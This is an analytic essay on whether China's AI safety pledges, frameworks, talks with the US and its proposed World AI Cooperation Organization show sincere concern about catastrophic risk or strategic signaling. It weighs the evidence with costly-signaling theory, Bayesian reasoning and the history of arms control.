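# Whether China's AI safety moves show real concern about catastrophic risk or strategic signaling

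## The disputed moves and the three ways of reading them

Since 2023, Chinese officials, companies and scientists have published risk frameworks for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), signed safety pledges, proposed a new international AI organization and opened talks on AI with the United States. Much of this activity concerns catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, rather than everyday harms such as fraud or bias. Analysts mostly agree about what happened but disagree about why.

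Most of the argument is about seven cases. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, covers the earliest of them. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), from the newsletter of an American policy group, cover the latest.

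- October 2023: President Xi Jinping introduces the Global AI Governance Initiative; a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization follows in July 2025.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva; in November the two presidents affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons.
- May 2024: Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, signs the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul; other Chinese companies later sign a domestic pledge.
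- September 2024: Chinese standards officials publish a national AI risk framework, with new versions in September 2025 and September 2026.
- February 2025: the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) makes its debut as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study or test the risks of advanced AI in other countries.
- May 2026: Beijing announces a new AI dialogue with Washington after a summit between Xi and President Trump; in September the two governments add a channel for AI incidents.
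- September 2026: Beijing dismisses an American AI executive's call to slow development as "fearmongering".

### The three readings

Each reading is a claim about why the people behind China's AI safety moves make them. The *sincere-concern reading* is that they fear catastrophic harm from AI. The *diplomacy reading* is that they want standing, partners and influence over international rules. The *competitive reading* is that they want to gain on the United States, either by slowing it or by trading safety talk for chips and technology.

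In 2024, Sheehan leaned toward the sincere-concern reading. He found "mounting evidence" that China shares the worry about extreme risks, but was cautious about how far up the hierarchy that worry reached. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) goes further, arguing that China already takes the risks seriously and that the hard part is persuading its officials that AI safety is not a way of holding China back. Thorbecke also offers a version of the diplomacy reading, since she thinks Beijing treats writing AI rules as a source of geopolitical power. The clearest American statement of the competitive reading is *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire expects that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and wants Washington to pair a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure.

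Chinese commentators apply the competitive reading to the United States. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) collects the views of Chinese experts for the state-run Global Times. These experts say that both the Americans who want to slow AI down and those who refuse to aim to contain China.

More than one reading can be true, because the motives do not exclude each other. In November 2023, for example, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time), at a British summit. Sheehan points out that the declaration put no new requirements on its signatories, and that Chinese officials had long feared that other countries would shut China out of international governance. Officials had a reason to sign whether they worried about loss of control (an AI system acting against its operators'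 intentions when they cannot correct or stop it), wanted China included in such governance, or both.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is an even plainer example of mixed motives. His September 2026 essay, which drew the "fearmongering" reply, asked the industry to slow itself down. It also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He argues in the same text that AI is dangerous and that America should stay ahead. Chinese officials can have mixed motives too. Analysts can usefully dispute how much each motive matters: whether fear would have been enough to produce the act without the other rewards, and whether the rewards would have been enough without the fear. Acts that require some sacrifice are better evidence on this than declarations that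 require none.

### What *anquan* covers

The three readings leave out the possibility that some of these moves address risks other than catastrophic ones. This is easy to miss because the Chinese word for safety, *anquan* (安全), also means security. Sheehan notes that its use in AI policy runs from extreme risks through the cybersecurity of models to content security, which means keeping AI outputs within the Communist Party's limits on political speech. The name of the national risk framework can fairly be translated either way. SCSP calls it a safety framework, while GMT8 Press' *"Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" 2.0 released* (2025) has "security" in the title.

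So a Chinese official can write sincerely about AI *anquan* without having catastrophe in mind. In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and secret police agency, warned about contaminated training data. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025), published in the English-language China Daily, gave the ministry's examples as false information, fabricated narratives and biased viewpoints. A foreign researcher counting official Chinese references to "AI safety" would include this warning, even though it is at least partly about propaganda.

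A year later the minister, Chen Yixin, set out six AI risks in a journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that leads on AI content rules. Martin (2026) summarized them in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Threats to political, institutional and ideological security came first, followed by AI-driven hacking, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls, algorithmic decisions in "social governance", and military uses. There is no good reason to doubt that Chen means it, since his job includes guarding the Party against rumors that could bring it down. But sincere fear for the regime does not support the sincere-concern reading, which is about catastrophic harm. Some of the risks on Chen's list could reach that scale, such as a successful attack on critical infrastructure, but Martin's summary does not mention loss of human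 control. The new version of the CAC's risk framework, released the day after Chen's essay, lists it as a core risk, so the two official texts on AI *anquan* center on different dangers.

Readers who know that *anquan* often means censorship can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a text that concerns something else. In July 2024 the Party leadership, in the decision of its Third Plenum (a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead), called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The call appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and the decision treats AI-generated content separately. Sheehan concluded from this context that the leadership had large-scale threats to public safety in mind. He could not tell which threats, because an official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in the People's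 Daily, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology". In an interview published in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), Sheehan described a shift over about a year, from a usage that mostly meant ideology and stability toward one closer to the Western sense. Since no single translation fits every text, the reader has to judge the meaning of *anquan* from the items listed around it.

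### Who "China" is

Each move reflects the motives of particular people, and "China" in this debate refers to at least seven groups of them. Outsiders can see some of these groups much more clearly than others.

Scientists' concern is the easiest to judge because they publish under their own names, and some of them did so early. Gao Wen, who runs a major AI laboratory and advises the government, coauthored a paper in 2021 on machines that improve themselves beyond human ability. He and his coauthors thought the result would be catastrophic without countermeasures. That was two years before Bletchley, when the view could gain China very little at any summit. Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, joined Western colleagues in 2023 in a warning about human extinction. Thorbecke cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that China's monthly output of papers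 on frontier AI safety rose roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Outsiders cannot see how much of this the government takes up. Sheehan observes that academics have a stronger voice in Chinese policy than their American peers have in the United States, because they fill the advisory bodies, but there is little public record of their advice.

Outsiders can see companies' models, their pledges and whatever test results they choose to release. By Concordia's count, which Thorbecke also reports, five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with at least one model release over the past year. It is unclear whether the other five did no safety testing or kept their results private. According to SCSP, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. The same analysis suggests that Chinese developers usually worry most about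 political content violations, which could put them out of business.

SCSP sorts the main state agencies into a "control" side and a "speed" side, though it admits that the two blur. The CAC and the Ministry of State Security are on the control side. The planning ministry (the National Development and Reform Commission) and the industry ministry are on the speed side, with a national plan that sets targets for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices of above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The agencies' plans and rules are public, but enforcement is much less visible and can differ from the text. Sheehan told Colville that he had expected the CAC to go easy on AI companies after it watered down its 2023 rules on generative AI, but entrepreneurs in Shanghai then told him that the regulator still tested their models constantly and kept changing what counted as unacceptable. The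 Ministry of State Security is even harder to read, since outsiders see little beyond its signed essays and warnings. The science ministry has a smaller voice. As early as 2021, its expert committee asked that AI stay under human control.

By contrast, outsiders hear from the foreign ministry every day but learn little about fear of AI, because its spokespeople's job is to defend China to foreigners. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that the ministry reacted harshly to Amodei, while much of the wider Chinese technology and policy community was merely skeptical, and some influential members were interested in slowing down as one possible response. An analyst who listened only to the ministry would have reported that China as a whole flatly refused to slow down.

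The views of Xi and the other top leaders matter most, but when asked what they understand about AI, Sheehan answered, "we don't really know." Outsiders can look at whom the leaders listen to. Xi sent Yao a letter of congratulation, and Gao led a Politburo study session on AI in 2018. Outsiders can also read speeches and Party decisions, and track how priorities change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017 as leaders' sense of China's technological and economic position changed. If so, a burst of safety activity may partly reflect confidence about the race, with no change in how dangerous the leaders think AI is.

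Having many actors also makes failure harder to interpret. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points to the overlapping mandates of the agencies behind the 2026 dialogue, and suggests that bureaucratic capacity may limit progress sooner than mistrust does. A delegation that arrives with nothing to offer may come from a government that is stalling, or from one whose ministries have not settled who is in charge.

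### Export controls

US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, are the background to nearly all of these moves. The main set dates from October 2022, and Washington has revised it several times. Companies train and run frontier AI on very large numbers of specialized chips, so a country without the best chips has less computing power. The limits on equipment also slow China's efforts to make its own chips. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the restrictions still barred China from the most advanced AI chips as of September 2026.

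Beijing wants relief from US chip export controls, and Washington can grant it, so China could offer safety commitments in exchange. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024), published around the time of the Geneva talks, argued that a credible Chinese commitment to reducing AI risks would answer many of the reasons Washington gives for the controls. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. The prospect of such a trade gave rise to the phrase "chips for safety" and to much of the American suspicion about China's motives.

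The suspicion is mutual. Washington justifies its chip export controls on national security grounds, and Thorbecke reports a warning from a social media account tied to Chinese state television that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Amodei's essay, which pairs a slowdown with chip restrictions, must have strengthened that suspicion. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a split among American specialists between those who think a safety dialogue needs controls at least as tight as now and those who think it needs looser ones. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would leave the controls out of the talks.

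When China complains about chip controls at a safety meeting, the complaint alone does not show whether its government is worried about catastrophe. A government that cared nothing about catastrophe would bring up chips, and a badly frightened one very probably would too, because it would also want the computing power and resent the country withholding it.

### What a wrong answer costs

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears from people in the American AI industry. They say that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't slow down unless China does. Since China won't, they conclude, America can't. The premise that China won't slow down is a claim about Chinese intentions, and Thompson notes that the people who rely on it often begin by saying they are not China experts.

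If the claim is wrong, and enough people with power in Beijing would accept limits that also applied to the United States, Washington passes up an agreement it could have had, and both countries go faster than either wants. The mistake also reinforces itself, because China has more reason to accelerate when it sees America doing so, and American pessimists then cite the result as proof that they were right. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose comments appear in *China, US launch AI dialogue*, sees a paradox in which each side seeks security through technological advantage and both become less secure.

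Suppose the trusting view is wrong, and Washington eases the chip rules or slows its own companies in exchange for promises that Beijing never meant to keep. China closes the gap, the danger is no smaller, and the United States has given up a lead it could have used to bargain or to work on safety. Chips already delivered are also hard to take back. McGuire's approach guards against this loss.

Confusion over *anquan* would cause a less visible failure. The two governments could sign a text on AI safety in good faith, after which one would test models for loss of control and the other would tighten control over what chatbots say about the Party. Mistaking one Chinese actor for another does similar damage, since Yao's warnings do not commit the Politburo and engineers need not share a foreign ministry spokesman's scorn.

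How much China's motives matter depends on what is being negotiated. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons-related misuse, which requires only self-interest from China. Sheehan recalls that the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, whose intentions it hardly trusted. An agreement to slow frontier AI development would require far more. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any such deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual slowdown. How much pressure Washington would need to apply depends on how much Beijing already fears the technology.

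## What evidence could separate the readings

Outsiders cannot directly observe how much Beijing fears AI. Scholars of international politics have worked on this kind of problem since the Cold War, when American analysts had to guess from speeches and troop movements whether Moscow wanted conquest or only security. These scholars ask how likely a government with other motives would have been to take each action.

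### What makes an act informative

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew the basic distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, explains that an actor can send signals with little sacrifice, while indices would take too much sacrifice to fake or are too much a part of what the actor is. A minister's call for vigilance about AI-designed bioweapons is a signal, whereas a regulator's decision to keep a leading Chinese model off the market for months because it could help design such a weapon would be an index.

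Later scholars call the first kind *cheap talk*, a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not the speaker is sincere. They call the second kind a *costly signal*, an act that a government would be unlikely to take without the intention it conveys, because the act requires a sacrifice. People who accuse Beijing of mere "signaling" are using the word in Jervis's older sense.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to make a commitment costly. They can tie their hands by creating an audience that will punish them later if they don't follow through, or they can sink costs by paying up front, as a country does when it mobilizes troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these differ in two respects at once: when the sender pays, and whether the payment depends on what the sender does next. Combining the two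 gives four kinds of cost. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*:

- Tied hands: the government pays later, and only if it breaks its word. CSET's examples include votes in international bodies and public commitments to test AI models.
- Sunk costs: the government pays at once, whatever it does afterwards, as with licensing rules for algorithms or large investments in testing facilities.
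- Installment costs: the government pays over the coming years, for instance for sustained verification of AI systems or an accounting of the chips in data centers.
- Reducible costs: the government pays at once but can earn the money back later, as with investments in AI models whose workings people can inspect.

China has already done several things on this list, including registering models and making public commitments, so an analyst also has to ask how costly they were. Quek ran experiments on how four kinds of costly signal affect credibility. For three of them, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. For the fourth, reducible costs, even a small cost helped. The experiments measured what observers believe, which may be wrong, but they suggest that a safety institute with a handful of staff should seem little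 more credible to foreigners than a speech.

A tied-hands signal also requires someone who can punish leaders for breaking their commitment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Chinese citizens have even fewer means of punishing their leaders, so the punishment would have to come from foreign governments or rivals within the Party.

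When using the cost of a safety measure as evidence of the government's motives, an analyst should count only the part that the government does not recover in some other way. Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilizing troops costs money but also raises the chance of winning the war, so a state may mobilize as a bluff. Similarly, a national laboratory that tests models for hacking ability is expensive, but its staff also learn a good deal about hacking.

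Fearon's and Slantchev's work mostly concerns threats. AI safety is closer to reassurance, in which a state tries to show that it would return cooperation rather than exploit it. The central result of Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a government sees an even chance that its rival will match a first step. It takes the step if it would gain more from mutual restraint than it would lose by being exploited. A government frightened of AI values mutual restraint at 10, and an unfrightened one values it at 4. A step that risks a loss of 7 then separates them, because only the frightened government takes it. But if the chance of a matching response falls to one in five, even the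 frightened government refuses any step that risks more than 2.5. Steps that risk between 1 and 2.5 still separate the two, but they are small and a hostile observer will easily dismiss them. The less a government trusts its rival to respond in kind, the less it will risk on a step that could reduce distrust. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, a set of laboratory experiments on Kydd's model, found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted.

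### How far one act should move an opinion

Bayes' rule turns this reasoning into arithmetic. For a reading R and a piece of evidence E:

P(R | E) = P(E | R) × P(R) / P(E)

P(R) is the prior, the probability an analyst gives a reading before seeing the evidence. P(E | R) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if the reading is right. P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the readings, and P(R | E) is the probability the analyst should give the reading after seeing the evidence. A government can have several motives at once, so each reading below is a claim about the main motive, which lets the three probabilities add up to one.

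Suppose an analyst gives each reading a probability of one third, and a Chinese official then gives a conference speech on the dangers of AI. The numbers here are illustrative. Almost any government would give such a speech, so its likelihood is 0.9 under the sincere-concern reading, 0.9 under the diplomacy reading and 0.8 under the competitive reading. The analyst's probabilities after the speech are about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.31, almost the same as before.

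Now suppose Beijing introduces a binding safety test that delays China's own models. If the likelihoods are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, the same calculation gives probabilities of 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08. In this example, even a government that feared catastrophe would take the step only half the time, but the step is still strong evidence of that fear because governments with other motives would rarely take it.

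For an analyst who starts out suspicious, with priors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the speech raises the probability of sincere concern to 0.11 and the binding test raises it to 0.45. Two careful analysts can therefore disagree about the same record, though an act that requires real sacrifice should change each one's estimate much more than a speech does.

That holds only if they settle the likelihoods honestly. Jervis's later work on psychology, as Snyder summarizes it, found that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see and overestimate how far an opponent intends the harm its actions cause. A skeptic who can find a competitive motive behind every Chinese act after the fact has in effect set the likelihood of every act under the signaling reading close to one, so no evidence will change his mind. Someone who believes the concern is real can make the same mistake by attributing every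 act to fear. Both can avoid this by writing down what each reading predicts before looking at the cases.

Bayes' rule also divides probability only among the explanations listed. A test that delays Chinese models is good evidence that officials fear something, but *anquan* ("safety" or "security") includes many concerns besides catastrophic risk. The CAC's constant testing for unacceptable content surely takes companies time and money, but it is evidence of how seriously the Party takes political speech. Analysts need to know what a test is for before counting it as evidence of sincere concern about catastrophic risk.

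### What a list of statements can prove

Much of the public case for Chinese sincerity consists of quotations. A good example is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo with eleven entries from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, so it has a stake in showing that Beijing would talk.

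In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and visible danger that people ignore. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework "as soon as possible" at a Shanghai conference.

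These are signals in Jervis's sense. The speakers were addressing Davos, the Security Council and an international conference, and their job was to make China look responsible. Ding also said that the rules should be made within the United Nations framework, where China has a Security Council veto and the support of many friendly governments. A government that mainly wanted influence over those rules would have written much the same speech.

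Collecting more speeches would add very little evidence, because officials repeat an agreed line. Even if ten speeches were independent pieces of evidence, with the likelihoods used above, the probability of the competitive reading would fall from a third to 0.13, but the sincere-concern and diplomacy readings would remain equal, at 0.43 each. Speeches that are equally likely under both readings can't separate them.

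Still, the memo is enough to refute some flat claims, such as that Chinese officials never raise loss of control or that Beijing refuses to discuss AI risk at all. Zhang's wording was more specific than Ding's. He spoke of "risks beyond human control" and a stop button more than three months before Bletchley, while Ding's rhino could refer to almost any harm that comes from racing. Statements like Zhang's also give foreign negotiators something to quote back at Beijing, which constrains it a little.

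Some entries are better evidence about individuals than about the state. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. There is little reason to doubt his concern, but he was not setting policy.

The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 is the most valuable entry on the list when judged by audience, because the Party wrote it to instruct its own officials. MIRI relies on The Economist, which read the decision as a sign that Xi takes the "doomers" seriously. But the decision is ambiguous, since Sheehan could not tell which threats the relevant passage referred to.

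### The arms control precedent

Foreign analysts have had this argument about China before, over nuclear weapons and missiles. In the early 1980s, Chinese organizations exported nuclear equipment without international safeguards and directly helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. Two decades later, China had joined most of the major nonproliferation agreements. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, found that by then China's nuclear exports were few and under safeguards, but its missile technology was still reaching Pakistan and Iran.

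The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston's 1996 article on Chinese arms control policy, "Learning Versus Adaptation", distinguishes two ways a government can change its behavior. A government that learns changes its beliefs about what makes it secure, while one that adapts changes only its tactics, perhaps because the old behavior has begun to harm its interests or embarrass it. The two can look alike from outside for years. Chinese AI policy raises the same question. Learning is close to the sincere-concern reading, and adaptation covers most of the other two.

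In his later book *Social States*, Johnston followed Chinese diplomats through the Conference on Disarmament, the nuclear test ban negotiations and other security bodies between 1980 and 2000. He looked for three processes: mimicking, in which newcomers copy what others in the group do; social influence, in which they go along to gain status or avoid disapproval; and persuasion, in which they change their minds. He concluded that contact with these institutions led Chinese officials to take on more cooperative commitments, including ones that constrained China itself. Foot notes in a review that Johnston's account allows for cooperative behavior without a change of belief.

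This is a problem for the calculation above. The test ban, which China signed in 1996, was a real constraint on a country that had tested far fewer weapons than the United States. If a wish for standing can help produce a commitment like that, we should expect some acts that constrain China under the diplomacy reading too, and a likelihood of 0.1 for the binding AI test looks too low. Raising it to 0.3 lowers the probability of the sincere-concern reading after the test from 0.77 to 0.59. That is still well above the initial one third, but no longer close to settling the matter.

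Medeiros gives Washington more of the credit. He argues that American incentives and pressure played a large and lasting part, and that their effect depended on how far Chinese officials accepted a given norm, whether the bureaucracy could carry it out, and Beijing's other priorities. In his account, China deepened its commitments in stages. It first accepted the principles, then joined treaties and limited some exports, then complied more fully, then wrote the commitments into its own export regulations, and finally supported international efforts. Along the way, it developed a community of specialists who could draft the rules and make them work.

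Those stages are useful markers for AI because the later ones require domestic law and trained people. However, Medeiros found that Beijing regarded some of its pledges as political commitments tied to its overall relationship with the United States, so American moves it saw as threatening, such as missile defense, pushed it away from arms control. A Chinese AI safety commitment could likewise be genuine and still lapse after a new round of export controls.

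That debate also had skeptics. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) quotes several American officials and analysts who said that China had no interest in limiting its own forces, including Elbridge Colby, who had been a senior Pentagon strategist early in the first Trump administration. Part of the disagreement arose because China has traditionally put more weight on broad declarations and self-restraint, and the United States on numerical limits and inspections. Beijing may therefore not propose inspections for a long time, even if its concern is real. This explains some of the missing costly signals, but declarations are still just as easy to fake.

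### When a frightened government holds back

The costly-signal approach has a major weakness in China's case, because a government may fear catastrophe and also believe that it is behind in the race. Slowing its own companies would then put it further behind a rival it distrusts without making the world much safer, since the most dangerous models would come from the rival anyway. Such a government would avoid costly steps, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it didn't care.

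If feeling behind makes a sincere government less likely to introduce the binding test, both the presence and the absence of a test become weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a sincere government had a 0.5 chance of introducing one, and the absence of a test lowered the probability of the sincere-concern reading from a third to 0.21. If feeling behind cuts that chance to 0.15, the absence of a test lowers the probability only to 0.31, and a test would raise it to 0.50.

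Singer and Sheehan trace swings in China's AI policy to leaders' confidence, so the timing of an act should affect how much it counts as evidence. A rule that slows Chinese developers is stronger evidence of real concern about catastrophic risk if it comes when leaders feel behind than if it comes when they feel confident.

A country short of advanced chips could also propose a cap on the largest training runs while giving up little, because the cap would bind the leader first. The competitive reading predicts that proposal. Restraint during a chip shortage would also reveal little about what China would do with plenty of chips. Patell and Guest call the American version of this the power-shift problem, in which a state's behavior while others can constrain it may be a poor guide to its behavior once they can't. They also describe a type-shift problem, in which the people in charge change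 and so do their aims. Both problems apply to Beijing, and evidence from 2024 about Chinese intentions may already have lost some of its value.

The best way around the objection is to look for measures that require money, openness or political effort but would slow China's AI development only slightly, such as funding safety research, publishing test results and maintaining a working channel for reporting accidents. A country that feared catastrophe could take all of these steps while trying to catch up. If China took none of them over several years, being behind would become a less convincing excuse.

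### Six tests

The table below lists what each reading predicts, so that the cases can serve as evidence for or against it. Some of these tests need to be applied carefully.

Foreigners can learn only afterward, if at all, what a government did when they weren't watching. Foreign researchers now translate Chinese AI rules quickly, and Chinese officials know it, so the usable evidence is mostly indirect. It includes papers written before the subject drew international attention (such as Gao Wen's in 2021), activity in the months between summits, and penalties that a company mentions but the government never publicized.

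Beijing's response to a safety measure that helps both sides would help separate the readings if Washington conceded nothing on chip export controls. Refusing to set up an accident hotline until China gets the chips would be much stronger evidence of strategic signaling than asking for chips in the same meeting.

The last test depends on Washington as much as on Beijing. If American restraint is only a speech, Chinese officials have good reason to discount it, and their failure to respond is not evidence for either reading. Patell and Guest think the United States would find it hard to make restraint credible, especially if it were certain to be the only country to gain powerful new capabilities.

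A Chinese analyst could fill in the same table for the United States. Amodei's proposal would do badly on separating safety from chips because it combined a slowdown with a ban on chip sales, yet he may well be sincere about the danger. This suggests that any single row is limited evidence of motive.

| Test | Sincere-concern reading predicts | Diplomacy reading predicts | Competitive reading predicts |
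|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to China's own developers | Regulators delay or block some Chinese models over catastrophic risks | Rules exist on paper but rarely delay a release | Chinese models face no delay, while Beijing asks for limits that bind American ones |
| Domestic or foreign audience | The same fears appear in Party documents and binding Chinese rules | The strongest language appears in speeches to foreigners | Warnings dwell on American laboratories, while domestic texts stress speed |
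| Money and staff | Permanent technical teams with computing power and growing budgets | A small secretariat that mostly runs conferences and foreign contacts | Few safety staff, with most effort going into chips and catching up |
| Behavior when nobody abroad is watching | Testing and enforcement continue between summits | Activity rises before summits and fades afterwards | Safety work is scarce outside talks with Washington |
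| Willingness to separate safety from chips | Beijing accepts useful safety measures without chip relief, though it may still ask for it | Beijing accepts them if the format gives it equal standing | Beijing holds them back until Washington eases the controls |
| Response to credible American restraint | Beijing matches at least part of it | Beijing praises it and proposes more talks | Beijing uses the time to close the gap |

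## China's global governance proposals and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's proposals for governing AI worldwide are a convenient first case for these tests because Beijing drafted most of the texts itself and could include whatever it thought important. This is also the case where the diplomacy reading is initially strongest, because diplomats presented the proposals to foreign audiences and almost nothing in them restricts a Chinese company.

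### The Initiative and Bletchley

Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment and infrastructure program. The United States had tightened its chip export controls the day before, though Chinese officials must have started writing the text earlier.

The Initiative is only a couple of pages long, and two passages bear on catastrophic risk. In one, China calls on governments to act together against the misuse of AI by terrorists and organized criminals. In the other, it proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk and asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Most of the remaining text is about who may develop AI and on what terms. The Initiative states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or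 social system. Companies that sell AI abroad must respect the sovereignty of the buyer's country, and nobody should use AI to interfere in another state's internal affairs. China also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, by which it means US export controls, though it doesn't name them.

The Initiative does address loss of control in one sentence, though much of the text around it is about foreign policy. Somebody in the Chinese system considered the subject worth including before any Western government had asked China to sign a text on it. But China would have given up nothing by including the sentence, and it used the same document to call for an end to chip restrictions.

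Two weeks later, China attended the British summit at Bletchley Park. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, shared the stage with the American commerce secretary at the opening session. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union (EU) recognized that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned the problem of keeping such models in line with human intentions. The declaration has the strongest language on catastrophic risk of any text in this section, and it came from a British-led process. In his speech, Wu repeated the Initiative's position that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI.

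The declaration put no new requirements on anyone, so China's actions at the meetings that followed are more informative. On Bletchley's second day, a smaller group of governments backed a plan to test new models before release. China was not in that group, but Britain had reserved some sessions for like-minded countries, so China's absence is not evidence that it was unwilling. China had a clearer choice at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 27 countries and the EU agreed to work toward shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps make biological weapons or evades human oversight. China took part in the summit but did not sign the agreement. In Paris in February 2025, it did sign a statement, mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, which the United States and Britain declined to join.

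This is close to what the diplomacy reading predicts, which is that China signs general declarations and texts about development but holds back when governments start to define which risks are intolerable. However, the Seoul text was not binding either, and Beijing may have objected to a group made up largely of American partners setting the thresholds. A government that feared catastrophe could have had the same objection, so the missing signature is only weak evidence for the diplomacy reading.

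### Development at the United Nations and in Shanghai

On July 1, 2024, the United Nations (UN) General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions. More than 140 countries sponsored it, including the United States. It concerns the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI, and calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a provision Beijing could cite against chip restrictions. It leaves out military AI and barely addresses catastrophic risk.

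On its own, that seems to count against the sincere-concern reading, but in context it does little to favor any of the three readings. A US resolution on AI from March 2024, which China co-sponsored, had "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in its title, yet it was largely about sustainable development and said little about catastrophic harm. Most of the General Assembly's 193 members have no frontier AI company and badly want access to the technology. Any government that wanted their votes would write about access, whether or not it feared catastrophe.

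The Global AI Governance Action Plan is better evidence because China didn't need anyone's vote for it. China released it on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the country's main annual AI event. The text, published in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". The plan's thirteen points cover topics including industrial adoption, computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards, government use and help for developing countries.

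One of the thirteen points covers safety, including risk assessment, stricter management of riskier systems, sharing threat information, emergency response, and research into making models easier to understand. Counting points is a crude measure, but one in thirteen probably overstates the attention to catastrophe, since the safety point covers *anquan* in its wide sense and includes data protection. But shared threat information and emergency response would be useful in a catastrophe, and they are more concrete than anything in the 2023 Initiative.

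On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, he warned delegates, many from developing countries, about an AI "monopoly" and presented the new body as a way to make AI "safe and equitable". Three days earlier, the White House had published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, which included a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Each government had some reason to think the other was using AI governance to compete.

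### The World AI Cooperation Organization in late 2026

WAICO went from proposal to treaty in less than a year. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Eight more countries joined shortly afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. China's legislature was the first to ratify the agreement, on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). By then the organization had 38 founding members.

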